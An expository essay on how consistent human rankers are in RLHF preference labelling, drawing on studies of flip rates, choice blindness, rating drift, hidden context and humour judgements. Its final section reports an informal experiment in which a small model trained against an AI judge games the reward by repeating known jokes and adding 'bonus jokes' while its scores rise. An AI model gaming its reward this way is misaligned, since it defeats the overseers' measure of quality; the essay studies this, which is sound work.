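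Any mixture in between is possible. Repeat agreement depends on the average of $e(1-e)$ across pairs. For a given average flip rate, that quantity is largest when all pairs are equally error-prone and smallest when every pair is either certain or a coin toss. As long as no pair is worse than a coin toss, 68% agreement implies a flip rate between 20% and 32%. The sampling uncertainty widens the range considerably:

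| Repeat agreement | Flip rate if all pairs are alike | Flip rate if pairs are certain or coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 57% | 31% | 43% |
| 68% | 20% | 32% |
| 79% | 12% | 21% |

The two cases differ in which labels are flipped as well as in the total. If errors are equally likely on every pair, the ranker sometimes reverses a strong preference, whereas errors from coin tosses occur only on pairs where the ranker hardly cares which answer wins.

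Both calculations assume independent errors, but people may well repeat their mistakes. A ranker who misunderstands a technical answer on Monday will probably misunderstand it on Thursday. If the errors on the two occasions have a correlation of 0.2, the equal-error estimate rises from 20% to 28%.

Ties have the opposite effect. Across the whole study, participants marked 18% of pairs as about the same. If they did so equally often on the repeats, 13 or 14 of the 24 misses were ties. Had participants been forced to choose, they would have picked their original answer in about half of these, which would put repeat agreement at about 77% and the flip rate at 13% to 23%. The 77% is probably too high, since people should rarely call a pair a tie after first preferring one answer.

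Agreement between people gives an indirect check on how often one person would repeat a choice. If two rankers choose the first answer of a pair with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their choices are independent, the average of their repeat agreements exceeds their agreement with each other by $(p_1-p_2)^2$. So people can't, on average, agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves. InstructGPT contractors agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, which implies that their average repeat agreement was at least as high and their flip rate was at most about 27%. This bound fails if the contractors made the same mistakes, for instance by skimming and favouring the longer answer.

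These figures are all for pairs, but the four retirement speeches show roughly what they imply for a full ranking. Suppose the gaps between the speeches' rewards are 1.7 times as wide as in the original example. A person who follows the Plackett–Luce model and ranks the speeches twice would then order a pair the same way 68% of the time, averaged over the six pairs. They would put the same speech first in both rankings 43% of the time, and would repeat the whole order about one time in eight.

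### Whether people notice a wrong label

Someone who records the wrong choice might still notice the mistake when shown that choice later. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this with a method psychologists call choice blindness. Fifty people each compared 20 pairs of answers from Anthropic's dataset. After some choices, they saw a new page with one answer under the words "You selected this response as the better one" and were asked to justify the choice. On four of the 20 pairs, the page showed the answer they had rejected.

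Participants noticed 9% of the 200 swaps, and 39 of the 50 noticed none. One participant had chosen an explanation of why Lucifer came to be called the "morning star". When shown the rejected answer instead, which wrongly described Lucifer as a planet, the participant praised it as specific and accurate.

This doesn't measure repeat agreement, because the page showed only one answer and participants couldn't compare the pair again. Many might have made their original choice if asked. Wu also counted a swap as noticed only if the written justification explicitly objected to it. Nine people who never objected described the swap in a questionnaire afterwards, and some justifications fitted the original choice better than the answer on the screen. The pairs may also have been hard to tell apart, since participants agreed with the dataset's existing labels only 56% of the time.

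The result suggests that asking rankers to explain their choices is a weak safeguard. A ranker who puts speech C in the wrong place may, when asked to justify the order, give a reason for putting it there. In the same paper, Wu also swapped labels deliberately, but to test how reward models respond rather than whether people notice.

### Scores that move

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent judgements in two existing datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people scored chatbot answers during conversations, and some scored the same answer to the same prompt more than once. The researchers found 44 cases in which the two scores differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

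The researchers attributed 25 of the 44 cases to "non-attitudes", a survey-research term for answers people give without having an opinion. In another 14, they thought the person had formed a judgement on the spot, based on whatever seemed important at the time. For example, an evasive answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model can seem balanced one day and unhelpful the next. If that's right, people have no settled preference on some pairs, so there is nothing for a label to reverse, much as in the coin-toss calculation above. But the researchers inferred these causes from the content, and they selected the 44 cases because the scores differed, so the cases don't show how common either cause is overall.

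A changed score also needn't change a ranking, since scoring everything 20 points lower on a bad day leaves the order as it was.

The second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings from 100 people of how harmful various prompts are. Here, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated an inconsistency ratio for each person on each theme, such as self-harm or privacy:

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the person's ratings within the theme}}{\text{expected variance for random prompts rated by that person}}$$

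A ratio well below 1 means that the person rated prompts on the same theme more similarly than prompts drawn at random from all those they rated. Most people's average ratios were below 1. These averages were spread along a continuum, with no separate cluster of bad annotators to remove, and age, education, politics and personality explained almost none of the differences between people. The theme accounted for more than four times as much of the variance as the person did.

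People with lower ratios rated prompts as more harmful. When the researchers split the group at the median, the difference averaged 13 points. According to the paper, removing the high-inconsistency annotators changes the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts. It is unclear how the researchers calculated that number. The appendix describes a simulation with five annotators per prompt, in which 17 verdicts changed when only the more consistent half voted and 11 changed when only the less consistent half did.

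The ratio is also a doubtful measure of error. Prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are, and a careful person who distinguishes between them will have a higher ratio than someone who rates them all 100. This could explain part of the link between consistency and strictness. The researchers leave open whether filtering people by the ratio would improve a reward model.

PluriHarms comes closest to a retest with three pairs of prompts that the researchers judged to be the same request in different words. The same person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points in 17% of cases. One person rated a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems at 100 in one wording and 0 in the other. However, the group as a whole rated one wording of the reactor request 15 points more harmful than the other, so some of the difference on that pair came from a shared reaction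 to the wording rather than one person's inconsistency.

The harm ratings are only indirect evidence about someone ranking four speeches, because they are absolute scores of prompts, not an ordering of answers. They make it plausible that a person's consistency varies by subject and is a matter of degree, but they don't show how often someone would reverse a preference between two speeches.

### When scores and choices conflict

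Changing the form of the question can change the ranking too. In *Peering Through Preferences*, Bansal, Dang and Grover (2023) collected scores from 1 to 7 for individual answers and direct choices between pairs of the same answers. When they treated the higher-scored answer in each pair as the preferred one, the result conflicted with the direct choice in 59.4% of 500 comparisons.

Most of that conflict comes from ties. In 45% of all comparisons, one method produced a tie and the other a winner. The two methods produced opposite winners in only 14%. When both produced a winner, it was the same one about two times in three.

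The scores and the choices came from separate groups of 13 workers, so the conflict includes ordinary disagreement between people and is weak evidence of how often one person would contradict themselves. But some workers' explanations suggest that the format itself matters. In one case, people choosing between two answers liked the denser one and found the other dull, while people scoring them one at a time penalised the dense answer for not following the instructions.

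### Near ties, screen position and fatigue

Near ties alone can produce a lot of inconsistency. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a person comparing two answers whose scores differ by 0.5 repeats their choice 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. They repeat it 61% of the time when the difference is 1, and 91% when it is 3. In a ranking of four answers, three of the six pairs are neighbours, and these usually have the smallest differences in score. A repeated ranking is therefore most likely to differ by a swap of neighbours, and least likely to move the best answer to the bottom.

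When two answers seem almost equally good, their positions on the screen can affect which one a person ranks higher. Wu cites an experiment by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, and nobody mentioned position as a reason.

A retest can hide position bias. Suppose a ranker can barely distinguish two speeches and picks the upper one 70% of the time. If both sessions list the speeches in the same order, the ranker picks the same speech twice 58% of the time. If the second session reverses the order, the figure falls to 42%. The ranker is equally biased in both cases but looks more consistent when the order stays the same. Shuffling the answers for every prompt stops this bias from favouring one kind of answer, though it still flips some labels.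 Without shuffling, if the interface always listed a particular model's answer last, the reward model could learn to favour that model's style when rankers were just picking the last answer out of habit.

Fatigue is harder to measure, and Ghafouri and colleagues mention it only in passing. A tired ranker with four essays to order may compare only their opening paragraphs or lengths. If so, the flip rate should rise during a session. An average would not show the rise, because flip rates of 10% in the morning and 30% in the afternoon average 20%, just as a steady 20% would. A short retest with a rested participant would also miss it. To detect it, a team would need to repeat items from both early and late in ordinary working sessions, perhaps as part of the hidden repeats that some teams use for quality control.

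### Preferences that go in a circle

A person can have steady preferences that can't be put in a consistent order. For example, a ranker might judge speeches on warmth, humour and brevity, and prefer whichever speech wins on more of the three.

| Quality | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth | A | B | C |
| Humour | B | C | A |
| Brevity | C | A | B |

Someone can judge every pair of speeches consistently and still rank the speeches differently the second time. Suppose a ranker judges speeches on warmth, brevity and humour, and prefers whichever speech wins on two of the three. Speech A beats B on warmth and brevity, B beats C on warmth and humour, and C beats A on humour and brevity. Asked about each pair separately, the ranker would give the same three answers every time, but any ranking of all three speeches must contradict at least one of those answers. Which one it contradicts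 may depend on something as minor as which speech the ranker read first, so it may change in a second ranking.

Random errors also produce circles. Suppose a ranker whose settled order is A, B, C, D judges the six pairs separately, with an independent 20% chance of error on each. The six judgements will contain a circle for 43% of prompts, or for 25% if the chance of error is 10%. Circles would be rarer if the errors were mostly on near ties, because swapping two neighbours in the order still leaves a valid order.

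Asking about pairs of answers separately can expose unsteady judgement within a single session, because the ranker may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. A complete ranking can't contain such a circle. The circle may come from random slips or from weighing several qualities. Asking about the same pairs again would help to tell which, since the circle should reappear if it comes from the ranker's criteria but usually won't if it comes from random slips.

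## Whether one person applies the same standard across prompts

Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* agreed with themselves 68% of the time on identical questions, but training data usually contains thousands of different prompts, each ranked once. The reward model has to fit all those rankings as if they followed a single standard.

A ranker can depart from a single standard in four ways. They may be more lenient on some prompts than on others, or change how much weight they give to criteria such as accuracy or liveliness. Their standard may drift over a long session or a project lasting months. They may also judge an answer differently depending on which other three they see with it. People call all four inconsistency, but a change in leniency does not harm a ranking, while the other three can mislead the reward model.

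### Why leniency does no harm

Suppose a ranker is generous about speeches and strict about recipes, so that every answer to prompt $x$ gets the same private bonus $f(x)$. The Bradley–Terry model depends only on the margin, and the bonus drops out of it:

$$\big(r(x,y_1)+f(x)\big)-\big(r(x,y_2)+f(x)\big)=r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)$$

In the Plackett–Luce model, the bonus multiplies the top and bottom of each fraction by $e^{f(x)}$, so it cancels there too.

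Adding the same bonus to every answer to a prompt also has no effect on the best policy. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), which introduced the training method of that name, defines two reward functions as equivalent if their difference depends only on the prompt. Equivalent reward functions predict the same preferences and lead to the same best policy under the usual penalty. The bonus multiplies each $e^{r/\beta}$ in the formula for that policy by the same factor, which cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1. In practice, a large bonus can make reinforcement learning less stable, so engineers subtract a baseline.

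This protection applies only to rankings. If the same person gave marks out of ten and engineers trained the reward model directly on those marks, it would learn to score speeches higher than recipes.

### Why changed weights do not cancel

Suppose each prompt in a set asks for an explanation of a scientific fact and comes with four kinds of answer. A is accurate but dull, B is fairly accurate and fairly lively, C is lively but wrong, and D is mediocre in both respects. A person who ranks by accuracy would order them A, B, D, C, while one who ranks by liveliness would order them C, B, D, A.

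Suppose that one ranker follows accuracy on half the prompts and liveliness on the other half, and applies both standards without error. B beats D every time, and in each of the other five pairs, each answer wins half the time. The table compares each answer's average score with the reward that a Bradley–Terry model would fit to the pairs. An answer scores 3 points for coming first, 2 for second, 1 for third and none for last.

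| Answer | Points when accuracy decides | Points when liveliness decides | Average | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, accurate but dull | 3 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
| B, fairly good at both | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.53 |
| C, lively but wrong | 0 | 3 | 1.5 | 0 |
| D, mediocre at both | 1 | 1 | 1 | −0.53 |

The reward model puts B first, although the ranker never did. It predicts only 58% of the labels correctly, counting the tie between A and C as half right. Every label followed a clear rule, but an engineer who saw that figure might conclude that the ranker was careless.

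The points in the table are calculated by the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by how many others it beats. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the training data. They prove that standard preference learning combines different contexts by Borda count. In the example, the hidden context is the criterion the ranker had in mind.

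B comes first when the person ranks by accuracy on between one third and two thirds of the prompts. If they rank by accuracy on 80% of the prompts, the fitted order is A, B, D, C, the same as the accuracy order, and the other 20% of rankings narrow the margins, as noise would. Changing criterion occasionally therefore does much less damage than switching often.

Someone who weighs accuracy and liveliness the same way on every prompt will still rank four answers by liveliness alone if all four are equally accurate. A ranking that follows liveliness therefore doesn't prove that the person's weights have changed. A reward model with fixed weights can fit both that ranking and one decided by differences in accuracy.

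### When the prompt reveals which standard applies

A good ranker should sometimes weigh the same qualities differently for different prompts. If half the prompts ask for revision notes and the other half for a quiz at a children's party, accuracy should matter more for the notes. The reward model takes the prompt as input along with the answer, so with enough examples of both kinds of prompt it can learn to weigh accuracy heavily for notes and liveliness heavily for quizzes. It could then predict every label in the example above.

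If nothing in the prompt or the answers indicates which criterion the ranker used, more data of the same kind won't help. When a ranker checks facts in the morning and looks for entertainment after lunch, the labels depend on the time of day, which the reward model isn't given. With more data, the model learns the average more precisely, but the average matches neither the morning's labels nor the afternoon's. The methods that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimate a range of possible scores for each answer instead of one number. A and C, which sometimes come first and sometimes last, should then get wide ranges, while B should get a narrow one. These ranges would reveal the conflict but wouldn't settle which criterion to use.

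Even when a reward model can learn how a ranker's standard varies between prompts, we may not want it to. Suppose a ranker trained as a chemist notices mistakes in answers about chemistry but can't check answers about medieval history, so they rank the history answers by how engaging the writing is. The topic is clear from the prompt, so the reward model can learn to reward accuracy in chemistry and engaging writing in history. It would predict the ranker's labels very well, but a policy trained on it could learn to write engaging history full of errors.

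### Choosing between different faults

Ziegler and colleagues wrote that consistent labeling was difficult even for honest labelers, themselves included. Often all four summaries had some defect, so labelers had to weigh one kind of defect against another.

Bad labelers also became harder to identify quickly, since an odd choice might reflect carelessness or a defensible view of which fault mattered most. The researchers regularly judged their models' output themselves because they knew they would try to do it honestly. But they were "epistemically uneasy" about reporting the results and, with one exception, left them out of the paper.

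This is an account of experience and does not measure how much anyone's weights changed. It fits Ghafouri and colleagues' interpretation that some PRISM participants seemed to judge the same answer by whatever felt important at the time. Neither source shows how often a ranker changes criteria between prompts. Finding out would require recording the reasons for many rankings or varying one quality of the answers at a time.

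Ziegler and colleagues doubted that averaging more labels would solve all the practical problems. They suggested asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary, or to correct it. Two people who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that both faults are real. This would also help a single ranker, who could describe a fault without having to weigh it against the others the same way each time.

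### Drift over a long project

Ziegler and colleagues first collected absolute scores, which drifted because labelers adjusted to the changing policy. As answers improve, an answer that would have earned 7 out of 10 in the first week may earn only 5 in the last. Rankings remove this problem if the labeler's only change is becoming stricter, because the same strictness applies to all four answers to a prompt.

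Ranking answers doesn't stop a person from changing how much weight they give to different qualities over time. A ranker who has read a thousand speeches may tire of the polished openings that first impressed them and begin to value surprise. Their early and late rankings then follow different standards, and the training data may not record the order. Ziegler and colleagues ran online experiments in which people kept labeling as the policy changed. They retrained the reward model 19 times during a run, each time on all the labels collected so far. If a ranker had shifted steadily from valuing accuracy to valuing liveliness, the last reward model would have learned a mixture of the ranker's old and new standards.

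Declines in quality were also hard to detect. The labeling company, Scale AI, mixed in test questions on which several trusted labelers had agreed. The test answers came from the starting model, so at first labelers couldn't tell them from ordinary ones, but the difference became visible as the policy changed. A labeler could then have taken more care over the test questions than the rest. Declines in quality often went unnoticed until a training run had finished, or well after. The researchers recommended collecting labels in batches, to leave time to check each batch before training on it.

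### The other three answers

Plackett–Luce rests on the strong assumption that the odds of choosing one speech over another don't depend on which other speeches are in the set. If speech A has a reward of 1.5 and speech B a reward of 1.0, the odds of choosing A over B are $e^{0.5}$, or about 1.65 to 1, in any set that contains both.

Real rankers may be more influenced by the other answers in the set. If an accurate but dull explanation and a lively but slightly inaccurate one appear beside two with glaring mistakes, the ranker may become alert to errors and prefer the accurate one. If the other two are tedious, the ranker may find the lively one a relief and prefer it. Such an effect may be why the dense answer in Bansal and colleagues' experiment did better beside a dull one than on its own, though different people judged it in each condition.

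Once engineers split a ranking of four answers into pairs, the label "A over B" doesn't record that C and D were also shown. Training on the whole ranking doesn't solve this. The Plackett–Luce loss includes all four rewards, but the model behind it assumes that the other answers can't change the odds between A and B. If answers are grouped at random, the influence of C and D will mostly add noise to the preference between A and B. It becomes a bias if one kind of answer regularly appears alongside answers that make it look better.

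The sets of answers a person ranks can vary widely within one project. Many of the sets Ziegler and colleagues collected contained four answers from one model. To track progress, they also collected sets with two answers from the starting model and two from the current policy, then added these to the training data. When two answers are clearly weaker than the other two, a ranker may focus on the differences between the models and pay less attention to the order within each pair. A team could test for this by showing the same two answers in different sets and counting how often their order changes.

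### First place among poor answers

The best of four superb speeches and the least bad of four dreadful ones are both ranked first, so a policy can't learn from rankings how much its answer to each prompt matters.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that rankings alone can't always identify the model a person prefers, even when only that person's preferences count. For example, one language model might give the better medical answer and another the better birthday message. Two people could rank the answers identically on both prompts yet disagree about which model is better overall, because one cares more about the medical answer. A training algorithm given only their rankings would have to choose the same model for both people, which would be the wrong model for one of them.

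The theorem applies when improving the answer to one prompt makes the answer to another worse. A policy that could give the best answer to every prompt would need only the order of each prompt's answers. Actual training involves trade-offs between prompts. When Whitfill and Slocum trained a model with direct preference optimization, its average loss fell, but its loss on 27 of 100 validation examples ended up higher than at the start.

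The Bradley–Terry model infers the gap between two answers' scores from how often people choose one over the other, which is a poor guide to how much the difference matters. Nearly everyone will prefer safe medical advice to dangerous advice, but nearly everyone will also prefer a text without an obvious spelling mistake to the same text with it, so the model gives both pairs a similar margin.

To measure importance directly, Whitfill and Slocum asked five labelers how much they would pay to replace one answer with the other. The labelers judged more than 25,000 pairs and said that naming a price took roughly 6–10% longer than giving a preference alone. In one small test, labelers judged answers to three prompts and then said which of two models they preferred overall. Training on prices picked the preferred model 90% of the time, compared with 83% for training on preferences alone. But the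 labelers never paid anything, and the prices people state can differ from what they would spend.

### Comparing answers to different prompts

Another way to relate two prompts is to ask whether an answer to one is better than an answer to the other. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that the mathematics doesn't require both answers to come from the same prompt. The reward model scores each prompt and answer together, so it can compare any two such pairs.

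They argue that comparing answers to different prompts produces fewer wrong labels than comparing answers to the same prompt. One model's answers to the same prompt tend to have similar true scores, while answers to different prompts are further apart on average. They assume that the chance of a correct label depends only on the distance between the two true scores, and rises with it. They also assume that the scores of answers to any one prompt form a symmetric distribution with a single peak, and the result requires some further mathematical conditions.

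Suppose the rewards for a prompt's answers follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the average reward also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. A ranker who follows the Bradley–Terry model would pick the answer with the higher true reward in about 73% of pairs from the same prompt and 78% of pairs from different prompts.

Sun and colleagues tested the idea with six language models and two datasets, and found that comparisons across prompts produced better reward models. The gains were largest when the two answers to each prompt were of similar quality, and mostly disappeared when they paired the best of ten answers with the worst. But the labels came from existing reward models, with some random error added, rather than from people. Those models give every answer a numerical score, so comparing a speech with a recipe is as easy as comparing two speeches.

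A person has no such number, so they would have to read two prompts and decide whether a decent retirement speech is better than an excellent lasagne recipe, which may not have a definite answer. The ranker's leniency, which cancels when both answers are to the same prompt, also adds $f(x_1)-f(x_2)$ to the margin when the prompts differ. If leniency in the example also varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1, the share of correct labels across prompts falls from 78% back to about 73%, which removes the advantage of comparing across prompts. The simulation leaves out this problem, so it can't show that one person should rank answers across prompts.

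### Inconsistency in the reward model itself

A reward model can give inconsistent scores even if the ranker was consistent. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested this in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* with a benchmark called Contrast Instructions. Each item has two similar prompts that need different answers, such as "What does RAM stand for in computing?" and the same question about ROM. They drew the items from datasets of translations, summaries, paraphrases and answers to technical questions.

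The researchers trained reward models from LLaMa-7B, a small language model by current standards. The models scored each prompt's own answer higher than the other prompt's answer 53.6% of the time, barely better than guessing. When the answer was fixed and the prompts were swapped, the correct prompt scored higher only 49.4% of the time. Three of the researchers did the same two tasks on a sample of 100 items, and their majority verdicts were right 82.8% and 81.7% of the time, respectively.

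These results are now mainly of historical interest, since they concern one small model and are weak evidence about the reward models of 2026. But they show why a team shouldn't blame the ranker for every inconsistent score. Standard training teaches a reward model to rank answers to the same prompt, never to match answers with prompts. If most of the rankings favor general qualities such as clear writing, the model can fit them without making much use of the prompt. A reward model with that weakness would also fail to learn that a ranker wants accuracy in revision notes and liveliness in a party quiz, even when the prompts make the difference obvious.

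## Ranking answers for humour

Suppose the prompt asks for a one-line joke for a statistician's retirement party, and the language model writes four:

- A: "She's retiring at 65, plus or minus three."
- B: "At her age, every birthday is an outlier."
- C: "Old statisticians never die, they just become insignificant."
- D: "When we said everyone would miss her, she asked about the sample size."

A ranker who has never heard of a margin of error won't understand A and will probably put it last. *SemEval-2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021) describes a humour-detection competition, HaHackathon, for which 20 Americans judged each of 10,000 short texts. Raters who recognised a joke but missed its point could choose "I don't get it". *Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) reports that, among the texts from a collection of jokes, at least one woman chose this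 option for 46% and at least one man for 33%, though women also supplied more of the ratings. Someone who doesn't understand A would put it last again next week, so this isn't a ranking error, and in the data it looks like taste. But an explanation might change the ranker's mind, and the statisticians at the party would understand A without one.

Joke B may offend some people. In the HaHackathon ratings, offensiveness correlated only weakly with funniness, at −0.13 for general offence and −0.19 for personal offence. But women and men differed in how funny they found some jokes. A joke about two condoms outside a gay bar averaged 2.6 among women and 1.6 among men, while a sexual joke about Japanese women averaged 1.0 among women and 2.2 among men. If a ranker always dislikes jokes about age, that taste will affect their rankings on every prompt where such a joke comes up.

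Joke C follows an old formula, and a ranker who knows it will mark it down. That judgement is also repeatable, but it depends on which jokes the ranker has heard, and the party guests may not have heard the same ones. Familiarity also grows during a project. *A symbolic description of punning riddles and its computer implementation* describes a test of an early joke generator in which 14 judges rated its puns and ordered sets of similar ones. The repetition was expected to cause "joke fatigue". Familiarity makes a retest harder to interpret too. The punchlines are no longer a surprise the second time, which spoils some jokes more than others, so a changed order doesn't necessarily mean the first one was wrong.

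A ranker's mood and the contrast between one joke and the next mostly produce ranking errors. A ranker who has just had bad news may find joke B cruel that day and harmless the next. Joke D may seem better right after a weak joke than after a strong one.

### Recognising a joke and finding it funny

People agree fairly well on whether something is a joke but poorly on how funny it is. For *A Crowd-Annotated Spanish Corpus for Humor Analysis* (2017), Castro, Chiruzzo and colleagues asked about 1,300 volunteers both questions for a set of 27,000 tweets. For *When Jokes Cross the Line* (2026), trained annotators judged whether YouTube videos contained humour. The figures below are Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement corrected for chance.

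| Ratings | Is it a joke? | How funny is it? |
|---|---|---|
| HaHackathon (Meaney and colleagues) | 0.74 | 0.12 |
| Spanish tweets, all volunteers (Castro and colleagues) | 0.57 | 0.16 |
| Spanish tweets, eleven busiest volunteers | 0.63 | 0.26 |
| YouTube videos (*When Jokes Cross the Line*) | 0.61 | not reported |

The first question is easier partly because HaHackathon told raters to look for signs of the genre, such as a setup and a punchline, and to ignore whether they laughed. All four retirement jokes would pass that test, so agreement on the first question doesn't help rank them.

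But the funniness scores probably exaggerate the problem for rankings. If one person gives every joke a 2 and another gives every joke a 4, alpha counts that as disagreement, but a difference in leniency doesn't affect how either person ranks the jokes. The jokes in the Spanish data were also mostly weak, averaging 1.35 on a scale from 1 to 5, so there were few real differences for people to agree about.

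HaHackathon also asked competitors to predict which jokes would divide people. Meaney and colleagues labelled a joke controversial if the variance of its ratings was above the median. The best system identified jokes with 98% accuracy, but the winner of the controversy task was right only 49% of the time, no better than chance. This may be partly because a variance calculated from 20 ratings is noisy and many jokes must have fallen close to the median. The systems also date from 2021, and current models might do better. Still, the result gives no reason to think that an engineer with one ranking per prompt could tell from the text alone which jokes a second person would rank differently.

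### Choosing the funniest

Each week *The New Yorker* prints a cartoon without a caption, and readers send in thousands of suggestions. Other readers then rate the captions online as "funny", "somewhat funny" or "unfunny". *Do Androids Laugh at Electric Sheep?* (2022) used more than 114 million of these ratings and scored each caption by its average.

In *Bridging the Creativity Understanding Gap*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked five experts, including well-known cartoonists and editors, to pick the funnier of two captions. They used two pairs of captions for each of 50 cartoons, one whose captions the crowd had ranked far apart and one whose captions it had ranked closer together.

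| | Ranks 1 and 1,000 | Ranks 30 and 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Two experts agree | 77% | 68% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.36 | 0.23 |
| Average expert agrees with the crowd | 78% | 62% |
| Best expert agrees with the crowd | 85% | 68% |
| Majority of experts agrees with the crowd | 84% | 66% |

On the easier pairs, the experts agreed slightly more often than the labelers who compared summaries of Reddit posts, at 72%. So when one joke is clearly better, humour doesn't always produce more disagreement than other tasks. But four answers from the same model may well be closer in quality than the top caption and the thousandth.

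On the harder pairs, the experts agreed with each other 68% of the time and with the crowd 62% of the time, so they may share a taste that the crowd doesn't. If they had the crowd's taste and departed from it only through independent mistakes, each picking the crowd's favourite at least half the time, they would on average agree with each other no more often than with the crowd. With only 50 pairs, though, the difference could be chance.

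None of these studies asked people to pick the funniest of four, but ratings from Jester, a joke-recommendation website from the University of California, Berkeley, allow a rough estimate. Visitors to the site score jokes from −10 to 10. According to *SimBench* (2025), the raters are volunteers of unknown background. The jokes range from puns to material that *Learning to Actively Learn* (2020) calls "grossly offensive".

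Higashi (2026), in *The shape of individual differences in judgment*, analysed the scores that 11,067 people gave to 150 Jester jokes. One person's scores had a correlation of only 0.34 with the average score from other people. The correlation was 0.44 for artworks and 0.59 for the attractiveness of faces in one large dataset. These correlations ignore differences in leniency, so they are a better guide to rankings than the alphas above.

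If people have nothing in common beyond this average, the correlation between two people's scores is 0.34², or about 0.12. Assuming that the scores follow a normal distribution, the chances of agreement are then:

| | Funnier of two | Funniest of four |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 50% | 25% |
| Two people | 54% | 29% |
| One person and the average of a large crowd | 61% | 38% |

For jokes like those in Jester, a second ranker would choose a different winner about seven times in ten. This estimate applies to randomly chosen jokes ranked by randomly chosen people. The caption experts came from one professional circle and judged pairs of captions that the crowd had already rated differently, which probably explains much of their higher agreement.

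A small test with model-written jokes is consistent with the low estimate. *HumorGen* (2026) had three people compare 60 pairs of jokes based on news headlines, and they agreed on 31.7% of the pairs. If that means all three chose the same joke, any two agreed about 54% of the time on average. Three people choosing at random would be unanimous on 25% of pairs, and with only 60 pairs the difference could be luck. The paper also reports an alpha above 0.4 for groups that included an AI judge, which is hard to reconcile with so little agreement among the people.

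### How an average can be steady when individuals aren't

An average over many raters can be reliable even when each rater is a poor guide to the next, because their individual reactions partly cancel. If the correlation between two raters is $\rho$, the correlation between the averages of two separate groups of $k$ raters is

$$R_k = \frac{k\rho}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

This is the Spearman–Brown formula. The table uses $\rho = 0.124$, taking HaHackathon's alpha for funniness as an estimate of the correlation between two raters.

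| Raters in the average | Correlation with another group's average | Correlation with one new person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.12 | 0.12 |
| 4 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| 20 | 0.74 | 0.30 |
| 123 | 0.95 | 0.34 |

Adding raters makes the average a much better predictor of another group's average, but its correlation with a new individual's ratings cannot exceed $\sqrt{0.124}$, or about 0.35. The last row uses 123 raters because that is the median number of votes per caption in the *New Yorker* data used in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026). A caption's rank can therefore be a fairly reliable measure of what that audience enjoys on average, but a poor predictor of whether a particular reader will laugh.

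### One person's laughter as a reward

A reward model trained on one person's rankings also averages, but over thousands of rankings by that person rather than over many people. This removes the ranker's random errors but keeps their taste. The more of the ranker's disagreement with the crowd was due to random error, the closer the model comes to the crowd's taste.

The Jester figures also allow a rough estimate of how well a reward model would match the crowd's taste if it perfectly learned one typical rater's settled preferences. If the variation in the rater's scores that the crowd's average doesn't explain is all random error, the correlation with the crowd's taste would be 1. If half of that variation is taste, the correlation would be 0.46, and if all of it is taste, the correlation would be 0.34 however many jokes the person ranked. Only repeated ratings could show where in this range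 a ranker falls, but a joke loses its surprise when repeated.

At least some of the disagreement about humour is a matter of taste. Higashi trained a model to estimate a person's preferences from their ratings. After 50 ratings, it predicted the person's other scores with a correlation of 0.40. Allowing for reversals, where a person likes a quality that the crowd dislikes or the other way round, hardly improved the predictions. The differences that the model could detect were therefore mostly in how much people cared about shared qualities. If that holds for rankers, a reward model trained on one person's rankings would tend to reward the qualities that the crowd values, but in the wrong proportions. This evidence is tentative because Higashi warns that the simpler model, which doesn't allow for reversals, can hide some of them.

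Models seem able to learn a crowd's taste. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 5,580 caption pairs labelled by the crowd's ranking. Its agreement with the crowd rose from 67% to 82% on pairs with a wide gap, compared with 78% for the average expert, and from 54% to 63% on pairs with a narrow gap. Instructing models to judge as a New York lawyer or a literature student helped much less. The researchers did not train on one person's choices, so the result doesn't show how well a single ranker's labels would have worked.

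The best expert was Bob Mankoff, the magazine's former cartoon editor, who agreed with the crowd on 85% of the wide-gap pairs. Someone like him might serve well as a single ranker for that audience. But the researchers could identify him as the best only because they had the crowd's ratings, which a team with one ranker lacks. The project behind *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, however, has a rule against treating crowd ratings of humour as ground truth and uses the magazine editors' choices instead.

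### Using an AI judge or a rubric

One alternative is to have an AI model judge the jokes instead of a person. In an informal experiment, a programmer used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to write jokes that GPT-4.1 would score highly. When the reward was only a funniness score from 1 to 5, Qwen repeated well-known jokes. The programmer then added originality to the scoring, and Qwen produced absurd jokes, often with a "bonus joke" at the end. With a later version of the prompt, which asked for humour and told the judge to consider originality, Qwen produced several jokes about people being scammed by the devil. The scores rose steadily in both versions, but the programmer found the jokes much less funny than GPT-4.1 rated them.

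The judge's scores also varied with the circumstances. One reader asked Claude, Anthropic's model, to score a joke from the experiment, and it gave 6 out of 10. When the reader added that many jokes would follow, some good and some bad, and asked for complete honesty, the score fell to 3. Another reader who tried a similar approach got a 7.

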